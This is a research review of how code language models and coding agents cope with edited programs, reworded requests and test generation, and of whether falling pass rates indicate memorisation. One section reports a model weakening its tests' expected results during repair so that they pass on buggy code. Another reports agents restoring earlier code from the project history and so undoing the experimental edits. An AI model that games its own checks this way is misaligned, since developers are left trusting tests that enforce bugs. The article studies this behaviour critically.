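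The figures for harmless edits have a further problem. These edits don't change the program's behaviour, so a test that fails afterwards should also fail on the original, unless it relies on a detail such as a variable's old name. Judging by the average pass rate, about a fifth of the tests failed after these edits. The models should make a similar number of ordinary mistakes on altered programs, but the 240 exceptions there are only 0.2% of all tests.

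Both discrepancies would disappear if the average pass rates counted suites that didn't run at all as 0%, while the count of individual tests left them out. In that case, about 17% of the altered variants and 21% of the harmless ones would have had no working suite, and harmless edits would rarely have led a model to expect a wrong result. But according to the paper, the researchers excluded programs whose tests still didn't compile after a second try, and in the string-counting example, a suite partly failed after a harmless edit. Haroon and colleagues have published their data, so a recount could show whether this explanation is right.

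### Did the model remember, overlook or reject?

A model could give 10 as the expected output of a program that prints 9 for at least three reasons. It might have memorized the original program, missed the edit, or detected the edit and treated it as a bug.

Haroon and colleagues favour the explanation that the model recognises a standard algorithm from its training data and writes down what that algorithm should print. CodeNet has been public since 2021, so the models could well have seen these programs. But a model could arrive at 10 without remembering the program. Someone who had never seen it could look at code that reads a number n and then a series of strings, and assume that it reads n of them. Tests based on that assumption would also fail on the altered program and pass on the original.

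If residual alignment comes from memorization, it should be less common on programs written after the model's training and more common on programs the model is more familiar with. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) runs this kind of check for bug fixing, comparing the fall in success after harmless edits with how predictable the original file is to the model. Haroon and colleagues have no comparable check.

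The model might also have overlooked the `- 1`. If it read the rest of the program correctly, it would then write exactly the tests that the researchers found. This could happen with an unfamiliar program too. Calculation mistakes are a less likely explanation, because a miscounted total would usually be wrong for both versions.

Researchers could check whether a model has overlooked the edit by giving it the altered program and the ten strings and asking only what the program prints. A model that answers 9 can follow the altered code. If it then writes a test with 10 as the expected output, something about writing tests must have led it to a different answer.

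The remaining possibility is that the model detected `range(n - 1)` and treated it as a mistake. That would be reasonable, since the program takes the number of strings as input and then skips the last one, with no comment explaining why. Haroon and colleagues describe the edit as a new requirement, such as treating the last entry as an end marker, but the model is never given that explanation. They mention in their introduction that a model may take an altered program for a faulty version of the original.

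If a programmer had typed `- 1` by accident, the test that expects 10 would fail and reveal the bug. Here, that test counts as the model's mistake only because the code is correct by definition.

This example offers a little evidence against the bug explanation. The prompt asked for tests that pass, so a model that suspected a bug would have had to ignore that request or mention the problem. GPT-5.2's test includes the message "All 10 unique strings should be counted" and doesn't mention the skipped string, so it seems more likely that the model expected the loop to read everything. But this is one test, and the model may have had reasons it didn't write down. Reading the models' explanations for a few hundred such tests would be more informative.

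### Do generated tests follow the code or the programmer's intention?

A test's oracle is the part that determines what counts as a correct result. Older tools such as EvoSuite run the program and record whatever it returns, so their oracles always match its actual behaviour. This is useful for regression testing, which detects later changes, but it can't reveal a logical mistake already in the program. A language model could in principle catch such mistakes by inferring what the programmer wanted.

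In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. They showed each model either the correct code or a version with a small planted fault, and asked whether a correct assertion (the statement in a test that gives the expected result) was right. The table shows how often the models accepted the correct assertions when the prompt included the whole class and its documentation.

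| Model | Shown correct code | Shown faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly capture the code's actual behaviour. A model that followed the code exactly would accept almost everything in the first column and almost nothing in the second, while one that judged only by the programmer's intention would score the same in both. The measured differences of 7 to 16 points fall between these extremes, which leaves room for other influences. The models also rejected many correct assertions even when the code was right.

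Names are one of those influences. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced descriptive test and variable names with meaningless ones, accuracy fell by as much as 15.4 points. A reader can infer what the programmer wanted from a name like `test_all_lengths_unique`, even if the code does something else.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write tests. On HumanEval, the models were given the same task description with either a correct or an incorrect program. With the correct program, 80.4% of their tests were right, compared with 57.1% with the incorrect one. The share of bugs that the tests detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. On 41 tasks from real projects, the tests detected 13.5% of the bugs when the models were given the corrected code and 7.1% when they were given the faulty code.

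This is the opposite of residual alignment. The faulty program misled the models even though HumanEval is a familiar benchmark and they had a description that could have corrected them. If they had relied mainly on memory, the faulty program should have made little difference. The same model can show both tendencies, and may follow the code in one test and its own expectation in the next.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, points out that when a test's expected result comes only from the model's knowledge, it can be wrong without any sign of it. If such a test fails, a developer can't tell whether the program or the test is at fault without working out the right result by hand.

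### What happens when the model can run its tests

Many tools let the model run its tests and repair the ones that fail. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied what this does when the code contains a bug in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). They took 145 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the developers had accepted into the code) from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect.

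Haroon and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tested, the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. The model had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers then ran the final test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Final test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault: fails only on faulty code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
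| Enforces the fault: passes only on faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak: passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid: fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A test that "reveals the fault" and a test with residual alignment both fail on the edited program and pass on the original, so the same test could fit either description. Haroon and colleagues count such a test as an error because they define the edited program as correct, while Charoosaei and colleagues count it as a success because they define the original as correct.

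Such tests made up about 20% of the total in the CodeNet experiment but less than 5% here. Among the tests that gave different results on the two versions, 78% to 87% passed only on the faulty code. The repair process is a likely cause. A test that expects the right result fails on the faulty code. The model then has to make it pass, which is easiest to do by changing the expected result. The categories apply only to the final version of each test, so a test that started out right and became wrong counts as enforcing the fault.

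The experiments also differ in other ways, including program size and whether the model saw the old code, so the repair process may not explain the whole difference. Classifying the first draft of each test in the same way would show how many correct expectations the model dropped during repair.

In one SciPy example, a planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings crashed. Most programmers would find that suspicious, but the model wrote a test requiring the call to raise an error. Tests that expect an error made up 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project.

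Tests that enforce a fault can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied. Once somebody fixes the bug, the test fails on the corrected code, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. The faults were artificial and only one model wrote the tests, so the percentages may not hold for real bugs and other models.

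Coverage and mutation scores, the usual measures of test quality, are not dependable when a model writes tests from buggy code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, coverage gave some indication of which models' tests were better at detecting the bugs, but it was no longer a reliable guide when they saw the buggy code. Mutation testing can't be applied to tests written from buggy code, because it requires every test to pass before the researchers plant any faults, and this excludes the tests that expose the existing bug.

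Extra information helps, but by widely varying amounts. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites for model-written programs detected at most about 30% of faults, even with a written specification and inputs known to trigger the faults. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 5 for human-written tests. However, the model received information relevant to each bug, while the human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better testers than people.

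### Tests for whole repositories that pass on broken code

Even when a model understands a program, the tests it writes may still pass if the program later breaks. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this on real software projects by having a model write tests and then running them on broken versions of the code.

*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 800 tasks, 500 of them from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 creates incorrect versions of the known bug fix, modelled on mistakes that language models often make. Each incorrect fix must compile and fail at least one of the project's own tests for the bug. Sun and colleagues then generate ten test suites per task and keep only the incorrect fixes that several of these suites miss.

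The table shows results for the 500 Python tasks. Each model wrote a test suite from scratch through mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets it run shell commands. The first results column is the share of suites that fail on the original bug and pass on the correct fix. The second and third are the shares of incorrect versions that the suites detect, first for simple rule-based faults and then for the agent's more realistic ones.

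| Model | Valid suite that reproduces the bug | Detects rule-based faults | Detects realistic faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.6% | 73.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.2% | 73.9% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.4% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.2% | 72.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.0% | 55.6% | 25.6% |

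(The paper's text gives 85.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on rule-based faults. The 75.4% in its table is more likely to be right, since it fits the reported average of 71.0% for the seven models.)

Six of the seven models score almost equally well at detecting simple faults but differ by up to 30 points on realistic ones, so a study that planted only simple faults would not show most of this difference. The scores in the last column are low partly because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose faults that generated tests tend to miss. These scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many everyday bugs their tests would catch.

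The detection rates may also be too high, because Sun and colleagues count a suite's detections even if it fails on the correct fix. A suite that fails on every version of the program would therefore appear to detect every fault. With DeepSeek V3.1, only one suite in ten both reproduced the bug and passed on the correct fix, so some of its detections could be false alarms.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much cruder change. In its 90 test-writing tasks, an agent writes tests for a behaviour described in plain language. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when the researchers replace that code with a stub, a placeholder that does nothing. Such a change should be easy to detect, but models newer than those in *SWE-Mutation* still write tests that miss it.

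In one task, the function under test processes email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The stub replaces the whole function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox where the program had already seen every message, so there was nothing to process. Its test expected a result of 0, no further calls to the mail server and an unchanged number of messages, so the stub passes too. The reference solution's tests use messages that the function must mark as read, delete or move, so they fail if the function doesn't work.

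The trivial test `count_words([], 3) == 0` has the same weakness, since it passes even on a function that always returns 0. A model that wrote more tests like this would look more robust to Haroon and colleagues' edits, but its tests would catch fewer bugs.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that when tests from the best models passed on the stub, weak assertions were a recurring cause. The tests often covered the right function but checked too little of what it did. Agents usually tested what the code should do, and rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

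To get the full score for a task, a model must also list the added tests accurately and cover all the cases that experts consider essential. GPT-5.4 scored highest, completing 44% of the test-writing tasks when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Every model compared on this point passed the stub check more often than the experts' checklist, so a test suite that detects a missing function may still leave out cases that a professional would expect.

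## Do coding agents working on whole repositories show the same weakness?

A coding agent that fixes a bug works from two specifications, the issue report and the existing code, and researchers can change each one separately. Changes that kept the useful information intact have usually lowered agents' success rates by a few percentage points or not at all. Success rates fell further when a change removed useful information, such as descriptive names or a statement of what the program should do.

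### Why an agent might be sturdier, or weaker

In most of the single-function experiments, the model wrote its program in one go and never saw it run. An agent works in a loop. It reads code, runs a command or makes an edit, looks at the result and decides what to do next. If an odd phrase leads it to write `>` where the task needs `>=`, a failing test can reveal the mistake in time to correct it. SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work this way, raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench from 3.8% to 12.5%, an early result cited in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology.

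The loop can't catch every mistake, because the agent doesn't see the reference tests and relies on the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. If it misreads the task, a test based on that misreading will pass on code with the same mistake.

An agent also has more chances to go wrong. A function-level prompt contains everything the model needs, but a repository can have hundreds of thousands of lines, and the agent must find the few that matter. It often searches for words from the issue report. If another piece of code contains the same words, the agent may start in the wrong place.

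### Harmless edits to the code

In the paired experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, agents attempted 54 issues in both the original repositories and randomly edited versions. The researchers used two scaffolds, the software that lets a model search, run and edit code. mini-SWE-agent is the simpler one, and OpenCode is a richer open-source tool. They ran each scaffold with four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on two benchmarks, for 16 combinations. The edits typically targeted about 7% of a repository's lines and always included the files that the fix had to change.

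The average resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations and rose by less than a point in the other three. In six combinations, the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the edits almost certainly do some harm. The table averages over the four models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate on original code | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
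| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79% | 3.7 points |

Over all 16 combinations, the drop averages 2.2 points, or just under 3% of the original resolve rate.

The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 issues, including one that lost 50 points, account for about two-thirds of the drop. The other 23 lost about 2.5 points on average. A developer using this agent would therefore see no difference on most bugs and a large difference on a few. Those few are hard to predict because no issue got worse in all eight combinations of model and scaffold.

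Agents resolved some issues more often in their altered form. With MiniMax and OpenCode, the resolution rate for one issue from the plotting library seaborn rose by 55 percentage points, so it was at most 45% for the original. Such gains may be rarer in this sample than in general, because Opus 4.5 had already solved every issue in it, and a resolution rate near 100% has little room to rise.

Mahmud and colleagues did not search for the edited versions that would confuse an agent most, so they describe their results as lower bounds on the harm such edits can do.

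### No model is the most robust everywhere

For three of the four pairings of scaffold and benchmark, ranking the models by issues resolved gave the same order before and after the edits. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

The ranking by robustness was much less stable. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 had the study's largest drop with mini-SWE-agent but lost the least of the four models with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and codebase, a pattern they call a "jagged robustness frontier".

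Some of this variation may be noise. Many of the drops are only a point or two apart, so the four models could easily rank differently in a repeat experiment. The difference between Qwen's drops of 0.2 and 5.5 points is harder to explain as noise. Either way, a model's robustness score in one scaffold is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

Mahmud and colleagues also report that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, was more robust on both benchmarks. The evidence is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where the four models lost an average of 3.65 points with OpenCode and none lost more than 4.2, so each lost at least 2. With mini-SWE-agent, the three models other than Opus lost an average of 0.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent's advantage is half a point and depends entirely on Qwen. The other three models lost more with mini-SWE-agent (an average of 1.7 points) than with OpenCode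 (0.7).

### Extra cost on the runs that succeed

Among successful runs, cost rose in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and barely changed with mini-SWE-agent.

Some of this increase would happen even if the edits didn't confuse the agent, because several of them insert dead methods or redundant blocks, and longer files cost more to process. In most combinations, cost per step rose along with total cost, which fits that explanation.

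Fewer steps don't necessarily mean easier work. With mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 took about 20% fewer steps on the edited repositories, but it wrote more than twice as much per step, and its total cost rose by 4%.

### How the edits led agents astray

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the runs by hand to see what happened in them. They mostly picked runs with unusual results or a high chance that the edits had interfered, so their examples show what can happen but not how often.

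In one run, Opus 4.5 searched the Openlibrary code for a keyword from the issue report. The edits had added unused variables containing that keyword, which cluttered the results and misdirected the search. One would expect this weakness in an agent that navigates by matching words.

Opus 4.5 also edited code that needed no repair, which risks breaking something. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, it tidied up the strange constructions in several places.

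Kimi K2.5 made a more serious mistake in the testing library pytest. One of the edits had split the text of a log message into two joined halves, which has no effect on the program. When a test failed after Kimi's fix, Kimi blamed the split text instead of its own change and submitted a fix that was wrong. The failed test should have alerted Kimi to its mistake, but the edit made another explanation plausible.

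In another qutebrowser run, MiniMax looked through the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. That is sensible, but it ruins the measurement because the agent is no longer working on the edited program. Agents did this often when a repository contained many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited each kind of decoy to ten files. Any agent that still undid the edits would have made the measured drop smaller.

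### Renaming things throughout a repository

The edits in that study renamed only local variables. Drăgoi renamed classes, methods and variables, about 900 per task, in two Java projects. He used a language model to generate new names close in meaning to the old ones, and updated the tests and the task description to match. Drăgoi also made two further versions of each task, the first adding rewritten control flow and the second also shuffling the order of the methods. Claude Code and Codex, the commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted 25 tasks ten times in each version.

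Neither agent did significantly worse on the edited code. Claude Code's average score was 1.6 to 2.6 points higher on the three edited versions than on the original, and Codex's changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same unchanged task, which was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

Finding no drop in such noisy data doesn't prove there is none, so Drăgoi also tested whether the scores were within 2.5 points of the original, close enough to count as equivalent. For Claude Code, 19 of the 25 tasks passed this test in all three versions. For Codex, 13 of 24 did, and the rest were inconclusive.

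However, the score is the share of a task's tests that pass, not a resolve rate. Most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, many of which check features that already worked. On a task with 200 tests, 2.5 points is five tests. An agent could leave the bug in place, fail the one or two tests that check for it, and still score 99%. A stable score shows that the edits didn't make the agents break more of the existing code, but it is weaker evidence that they fixed as many bugs. Counting only the runs that passed every test would give a figure comparable with the other studies.

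Both agents seemed to explore more when Drăgoi applied all the edits, reading roughly 15% more lines. The increase was not statistically significant for Codex and was barely significant for Claude Code, for which only 13 tasks had complete records. Drăgoi suggests that the extra reading might explain why Claude Code did slightly better on edited code, but the data are too sparse to confirm this.

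A larger study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found clear losses from renaming. It tested four kinds of change to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, separately and together: rewording the issue report, replacing the project's own names for files, classes and functions, reordering the definitions in the files that need fixing, and rewriting the code near the bug. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent. The table gives the original resolve rate and the change in percentage points.

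| | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original resolve rate | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue report reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Names replaced | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four changes | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points when Chen and colleagues applied all the changes. They tested it only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of having leaked into training data, so its result doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

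New names hurt the agents' performance more than any other single change, and they also raised the number of actions per task by 33% to 112%. When Chen and colleagues combined all the changes, more than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and reading code. In one task from Django, a popular web framework, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

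The quality of the new names may explain much of the difference from Drăgoi's results. Chen and colleagues split names into words and replaced each word consistently. Some replacements keep the meaning, such as `storage_engine/object_models/entries` for Django's folder `db/models/fields`. But `QuerySet`, the class that represents a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, which would puzzle a programmer who didn't know Django. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of familiar names, but less informative names could also cause it. At the function level, Codex also did worse when variable names stopped being helpful.

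Other differences between the studies could matter too. Drăgoi tested commercial agents on less famous Java projects and renamed only code near the fix. Running one agent on the same repository, with names replaced first by faithful synonyms and then by arbitrary words, would show how much the results depend on the quality of the names.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renames up to 19 symbols in a software library and records whether the agent writes the new name, the old one, both, or an invented one. It records the names because a pass rate can't show which mistake the agent made. Code that uses a wrong name often fails as soon as it loads, whether the agent remembered the old name or made one up. An agent that keeps writing the old name is relying on what it learned in training, even though it has been given the new name.

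### Shorter and more casual requests

Most requests to coding agents don't read like GitHub issues. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The tone also differed, with 87% of the real requests casual and 94% of the benchmark descriptions formal.

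To find out how much this matters, Kim and colleagues turned benchmark tasks into families of variants that share the same code, tests and reference fix. The procedure had two main steps:

1. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each description into categories without rewriting them. For a bug, these were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment, and anything else. For a new feature, they were the request, the motivation, and anything else.
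2. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the style of a real request, casual and imperative, while keeping code, error messages and file paths intact.

After the first step, the researchers can leave out whole categories. A full bug report might become a single sentence asking the agent to fix an error, followed by the error message. They could use only tasks that had every category, and 381 families remained after quality checks, 192 for bugs and 189 for features. For about a hundred of the bug reports considered at this stage, the researchers had to add the environment details to both the original and the variants.

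The main test set contains one realistic variant from each family. About three-quarters of them give only the problem or request, and the rest add miscellaneous details. Seven models running in mini-SWE-agent attempted each task three times with the original description and three times with the realistic one. All seven did worse with the realistic descriptions, by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and the average relative loss was 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3, the weakest model, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%.

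Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth on the original descriptions to second on the realistic ones.

### How much of the loss comes from wording?

Kim and colleagues separated style from content by removing one category at a time. Four models attempted every version. The table gives their average resolve rates on the bug fixes.

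| Version of the bug report | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 56% |
| Casual style, all information kept | 56% |
| Miscellaneous details removed | 54% |
| Environment removed as well | 55% |
| Steps to reproduce removed as well | 54% |
| Desired behaviour removed as well | 46% |

For bugs, practically the whole drop comes from lost information. The casual style made no difference on average. Removing the statement of desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points, a statistically significant loss for all four models, and removing everything else lowered them by 1.8 points in total.

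The split between the effects of style and missing information is less clear for features. The casual style lowered the average resolve rate by 1.8 points, and removing information lowered it by another 2.7, so style could account for as much as 40% of the loss. But restyling did not significantly change any single model's rate, and the direction of the change varied between models. Removing the motivation lowered the average rate by 3.4 points, with a clear effect in only one of the four models. The net loss from removing information was only 2.7 points because the models did slightly better without the miscellaneous details.

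The rewording results from Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They had one language model rewrite the issue reports and another check that no requirement was missing. Two of the three models tested resolved exactly the same share of issues as before, and the third's share fell by 2 points.

Like the request to "count the long words", a bug report that omits the desired behaviour can have several reasonable solutions, and the reference tests may accept only one of them. The 8-point loss for bugs is therefore also not a robustness failure in the usual sense.

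Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements describing the behaviour the tests will check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the task description before sorting it into categories. In a bug report, the requirements would probably fall under desired behaviour, so removing that category may also remove the explanation of what the tests check. The feature categories have no separate place for desired behaviour, which may be one reason features lost less.

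The drop therefore measures how well agents guess unstated requirements when they have no one to ask. The finding is still useful to someone writing a request, because only 5% of the real bug reports described the desired behaviour, and adding that description helped more than adding any other detail.

An earlier study reported a much larger effect. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang used telemetry (usage data recorded by software) to learn how developers phrase requests to a chat-based coding agent, then rewrote formal issue reports to match. They found that benchmarks overestimate some models' ability by over 50% relative to baseline performance.

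That figure is a ratio, not a difference in percentage points. If the baseline is the score on the user-style requests, a model that solves 40% of them would have to solve more than 60% of the original issues to be overestimated by over 50%. If the baseline is the original score, a model that solves 60% of the original issues would have to solve less than 30% of the user-style requests. On the first reading, the comparable figure for RealSWE is about 16%, because losing 13.6% of the original score makes the original about 16% higher than the realistic score. The 50% applies only to some models, while the 16% is an average over seven.

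Kim and colleagues point out that the rewriting in *Saving SWE-Bench* changed several properties of each request at once, so its result can't show how much of the loss came from tone and how much from missing details. Their experiment suggests that missing details matter far more, at least for bugs.

### When the task changes during the work

Real users also add requirements as they go. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents in long sessions with a simulated user, who is either neutral or a demanding expert who finds fault with the work. With the demanding user, GPT 5.5's resolve rate fell from 29.3% to 25.3%, and Opus 4.8's from 29.3% to 22.7%. Tone alone does not explain the drop, because the sessions with the demanding user also had nearly twice as many exchanges, which gave the agents more chances to forget an earlier requirement or break something that had worked.

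*SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the agent's workspace in the middle of a task. It saves the agent's state and continues from it twice, once with the change and once without, so both continuations share the same history. The agent has to notice what is different, keep the work that is still valid and redo the rest. The change is closer to the altered tasks in earlier experiments than to a paraphrase, because the old plan may no longer be right. Across 17 agent systems, including ones that ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents that succeeded without the change often failed with it. The original tests would have missed some of these failures, because they don't check whether the agent preserved valid work or relied on outdated evidence.

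### Are agents more robust than models that write single functions?

On average, the effects are about the same size for agents as for models writing single functions. In relative terms, the harmless code edits by Mahmud and colleagues lowered agents' resolve rate by just under 3%, and the everyday rewordings in NLPerturbator lowered the pass rate on single functions by 2% to 3%. Careful paraphrases had almost no average effect in either setting.

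The large losses at the function level, such as the 58% drop for CodeGen-16B-mono, came from worst-case scores. There are no equivalent scores for these agents, and variation between runs would make such scores hard to interpret.

Drăgoi finds that agents hold up better than standalone models. In one study he cites, seven models that repaired bugs without tools lost 4.1% to 16.0% of their success after similar edits. In another, models had to predict what a program returns, and harmless edits reduced accuracy by as much as 68% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for Gemini 3. Those models are recent, so fragility can have causes other than a weak model. But an agent given the same question could run the program and read the answer.

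This makes the feedback loop a plausible source of robustness, though no experiment has isolated its effect. The agent studies used different models and tasks from the function-level ones. Their edits also made up a smaller share of what the model could read, since a variant with 7% of its lines changed is still mostly original code. Mahmud and colleagues compared two scaffolds, but both let the model run code, so the comparison can't show how the model would do without feedback. A fairer test would give one model the same edited repositories twice, once with its tools and once with the relevant files pasted into a single prompt. If performance dropped much more without the tools, the robustness could be attributed to the feedback loop.

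## Does a fall in the pass rate show that the model memorised the task?

A fall in the pass rate doesn't by itself show that the model memorised the task, because a model can work out one version of a task and fail another for reasons unrelated to memory. Several of the studies above treat such a fall as a sign of memorisation, on the reasoning that a model able to work out the original solution would also solve a slightly changed version.

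### Rival explanations and what they predict

Suppose a model solves "count the words with at least n letters" but fails when the task is edited. Rerunning the unchanged task shows how much of the failure could be due to chance, but there are at least five other possible causes.

The model may have seen the problem and its solution in training and be recalling them. This recall might depend on the exact wording, or it might work even after a paraphrase, so that the model gives the old answer whenever the task looks familiar.

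The model may also rely on names and comments, which usually describe the code correctly, so renaming `count_words` to `x7` removes a real clue. The pass rate could also fall because the altered text is unfamiliar or longer. A story about a sign painter or a block of dead code gives the model more to read and more chances to misread.

The last two causes lie in the variant. It may be harder than the original, as many of the AlgoBench problems are. It may also contain a fault that makes a correct answer fail the tests, as when an automatic paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence.

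The table shows how each cause should affect the pass rate. A "new" task here is one that nobody had published when the model's training ended.

| Cause | Seen task, reworded | Seen task, altered | New task, reworded | New task, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tied to the wording | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Recall that survives rewording | Steady | Falls, often with the old answer | Steady | Steady |
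| Reliance on names | Falls if names change | Falls if names change | Falls if names change | Falls if names change |
| Unfamiliar or longer text | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Harder variant | Steady | Falls | Steady | Falls |
| Faulty variant | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Only recall makes the pass rate fall more on tasks the model saw in training than on new ones. An experiment that uses only well-known tasks therefore can't separate recall from the other causes, however large the fall is.

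### Shortcuts and degrees of memory

Most of these failures fit an explanation that researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In most code, a function called `remove_lowercase` does remove lowercase letters, so the name is a good guide to what the function does unless someone has changed it.

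Recall is an extreme case, in which the text of one problem cues one solution. A habit such as writing `>=` after "at least" works for thousands of problems, and most people would call it knowledge. Many habits fall in between, such as recognising a standard exercise and adapting the usual algorithm.

Codex must have seen many copies of Fizz Buzz, yet it solved the exercise with almost all other pairs of divisors. It had probably memorised the exercise and could also generalise from it. It is more useful to ask how much seeing a task in training raises the pass rate, and how far the task can change before that advantage disappears.

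### Solving a task without enough information

Success on a task that the prompt doesn't fully describe is stronger evidence of memorisation than failure on a changed task, because it has fewer possible explanations. In 2022, Karmakar and colleagues removed the input and output specifications, which say how the program must read its data and print its result, from 100 HackerRank exercises. Codex still wrote accepted programs for 84 of them.

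Some of those formats are conventional, so a programmer who knew the site might guess them. A second test left less room for guessing. Karmakar and colleagues took 88 exercises whose first sentence doesn't state the goal and gave Codex only that sentence. It produced the full accepted solution for 33 of them. In one case, the prompt was only that Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet with a list of student IDs, marks, class and name. Codex wrote a program that read the data in the format HackerRank expected and calculated the average mark, which was the missing goal. The prompt doesn't mention an average, so recall is by far the best explanation.

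Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, applied the same idea to repositories. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives all ten models' results, taken from the paper's chart.

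| Source of the issues | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% | 43–59% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 46–56% |

Some issues mention a file path or an import, which reveals the answer. Without those issues, the averages were 59% on SWE-bench Verified and 39% on the newer issues, so the gap remained.

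The 50% on newer issues shows how well a model can guess from general knowledge of a project. Someone who knows the machine-learning library scikit-learn can guess where its `RidgeClassifierCV` class is defined without having seen the bug. Recall of particular tasks could therefore account for at most the remaining 17 points or so, and some of those may have other causes. For example, human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to name.

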